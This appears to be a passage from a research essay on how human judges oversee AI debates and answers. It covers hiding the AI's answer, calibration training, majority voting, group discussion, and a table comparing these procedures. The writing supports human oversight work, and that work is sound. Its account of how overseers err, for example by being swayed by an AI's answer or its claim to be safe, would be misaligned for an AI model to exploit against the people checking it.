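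A table of this kind makes it easy to count objections instead of weighing them. Suppose three findings each count against the first hypothesis by 1.2 to 1, and one finding counts against the second by 10 to 1. The first hypothesis has more findings against it, but together they amount to only about 1.7 to 1. A judge who counted objections in a debate would make the same mistake.

Forensic scientists have tried controlling what the examiner knows. In an experiment published in 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had matched years earlier, but told them that the pair came from a notorious mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. Dror and other researchers later proposed linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners analyse the mark from the crime scene and record what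 they see before looking at the suspect's print. They receive other information about the case only when they need it.

The 2006 experiment shows that irrelevant information can change an expert's opinion, but it doesn't test the remedy. An overseer could apply that remedy by studying the evidence and recording a credence before seeing the AI's answer. Ten people did the web research for Recchia and colleagues without seeing GPT-4's answers. On average they did about as well as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Hiding the answer may therefore make people's mistakes less alike without making a typical person more accurate, though ten people are too few to be sure.

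Keeping the AI's answer hidden may also be hard. Recchia and colleagues warn that judges may guess what a system would say, for example when deciding whether its claim to be safe is true. Recording a credence first is risky because people may feel committed to what they wrote.

### Calibration training

Feedback can teach people to state more accurate probabilities, but the skill doesn't always carry over to other tasks. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. People improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. They also improved modestly on several related tasks, but not at all on two others.

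This suggests that an overseer could get most of the benefit from one long session. The choice of practice questions also matters, because training on stories with known answers might not help someone who has to judge a legal argument or a safety test. The New York judges learned the correct answer after every session and were still overconfident at the top of the scale, so feedback alone didn't eliminate overconfidence even on the task they were practising.

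Feedback can correct underconfidence as well as overconfidence. A judge who learns that the answers they were 70% sure of were right 85% of the time has a reason to become more confident, which a general warning against overconfidence would not give them.

### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues tested whether groups of people judge AI debates better than individuals do. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

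Most of this improvement came from the debate. Of the 216 people in these groups, 19.9% switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 6.9% switched the other way, so individual accuracy rose by 13 points. Voting made that gain look larger. If three people vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). That would turn a rise from 46% to 59% among individuals into one from 44% to 63% among majorities, very close to what the researchers found.

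Voting therefore helps when judges are usually right and does harm when they are usually wrong. The table's figures apply to three judges whose mistakes are independent.

| Accuracy of each judge | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy when all three agree | Accuracy when they split two to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 35% | 45% |
| 60% | 65% | 77% | 60% |
| 88% | 96% | 99.7% | 88% |

The 88% in the last row is the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' judges in debates. When the researchers pooled up to six judgments on each question, accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%, depending on the method. This large improvement is almost what we would expect if the judges' mistakes were independent. But the test had only 47 questions, so the difference between 95% and 98% is one or two questions. Khan and colleagues don't know whether pooling mainly corrected careless judges or made up for debates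 in which the honest side had argued badly.

The last two columns of the table show another benefit. Even if all three judges report 99% confidence, a split vote shows that the question is still open. This works only if the judges don't all make the same mistake.

Letting the judges talk to one another did not improve their accuracy. Carro and colleagues put 127 people in small groups for three to ten minutes to discuss the debate they had read. Accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, and it was 62.2% after the discussion. Among the 50 people who had started with a false belief about the general subject, accuracy stayed at 48% during the discussion while average confidence rose from 63 to 68.

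In another version, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. People's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. Forcing a group to agree could be worse. When the judges were three copies of one AI model, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. The researchers didn't compare forced and free discussion among people.

### Choosing a procedure

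The procedures differ a good deal in how much time they take and how likely they are to leave judges too unsure.

| Procedure | Strength of evidence | Extra time | Risk of too much doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory extra round | No direct test with people | One more round, only for judges who would have stopped | Probably low |
| Arguments for both answers | One randomised experiment, with a gain only when the AI was wrong | A few minutes of reading | High, since Brier scores got worse |
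| Deliberate reflection | Many trials in medicine, with conflicting results | Three and a half minutes per case for Costa Filho and colleagues | Moderate, mainly on easy cases |
| List of possible faults | Randomised evidence in medicine, if the right item is listed | Probably short | Unknown |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Two experiments, with little sign of benefit | Long | Unknown |
| Hiding the AI's answer at first | Little direct evidence that it helps | Short | Probably low |
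| Calibration training | Good on the practised task, uncertain on others | One long session | Low, if feedback also corrects underconfidence |
| Separate votes | Two experiments with AI debates | One full judgment per extra judge | Low for the verdict, but an average credence can be too cautious |

Separate voting is the best choice where judges are usually right, because it improves the verdict without requiring anyone to doubt a well-supported answer. It also takes the most people's time. A project could save money by adding judges to only some debates, as long as these include a random sample of the debates with confident verdicts.

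A compulsory extra round is worth using even before anyone has tested it, at least when AI systems are debating, because they can easily write another reply and the judge needs only a few more minutes to read it. Asking every judge to argue against their own answer is harder to justify, because the medical trials suggest that judges who lack the relevant knowledge may talk themselves out of a right answer as often as a wrong one.
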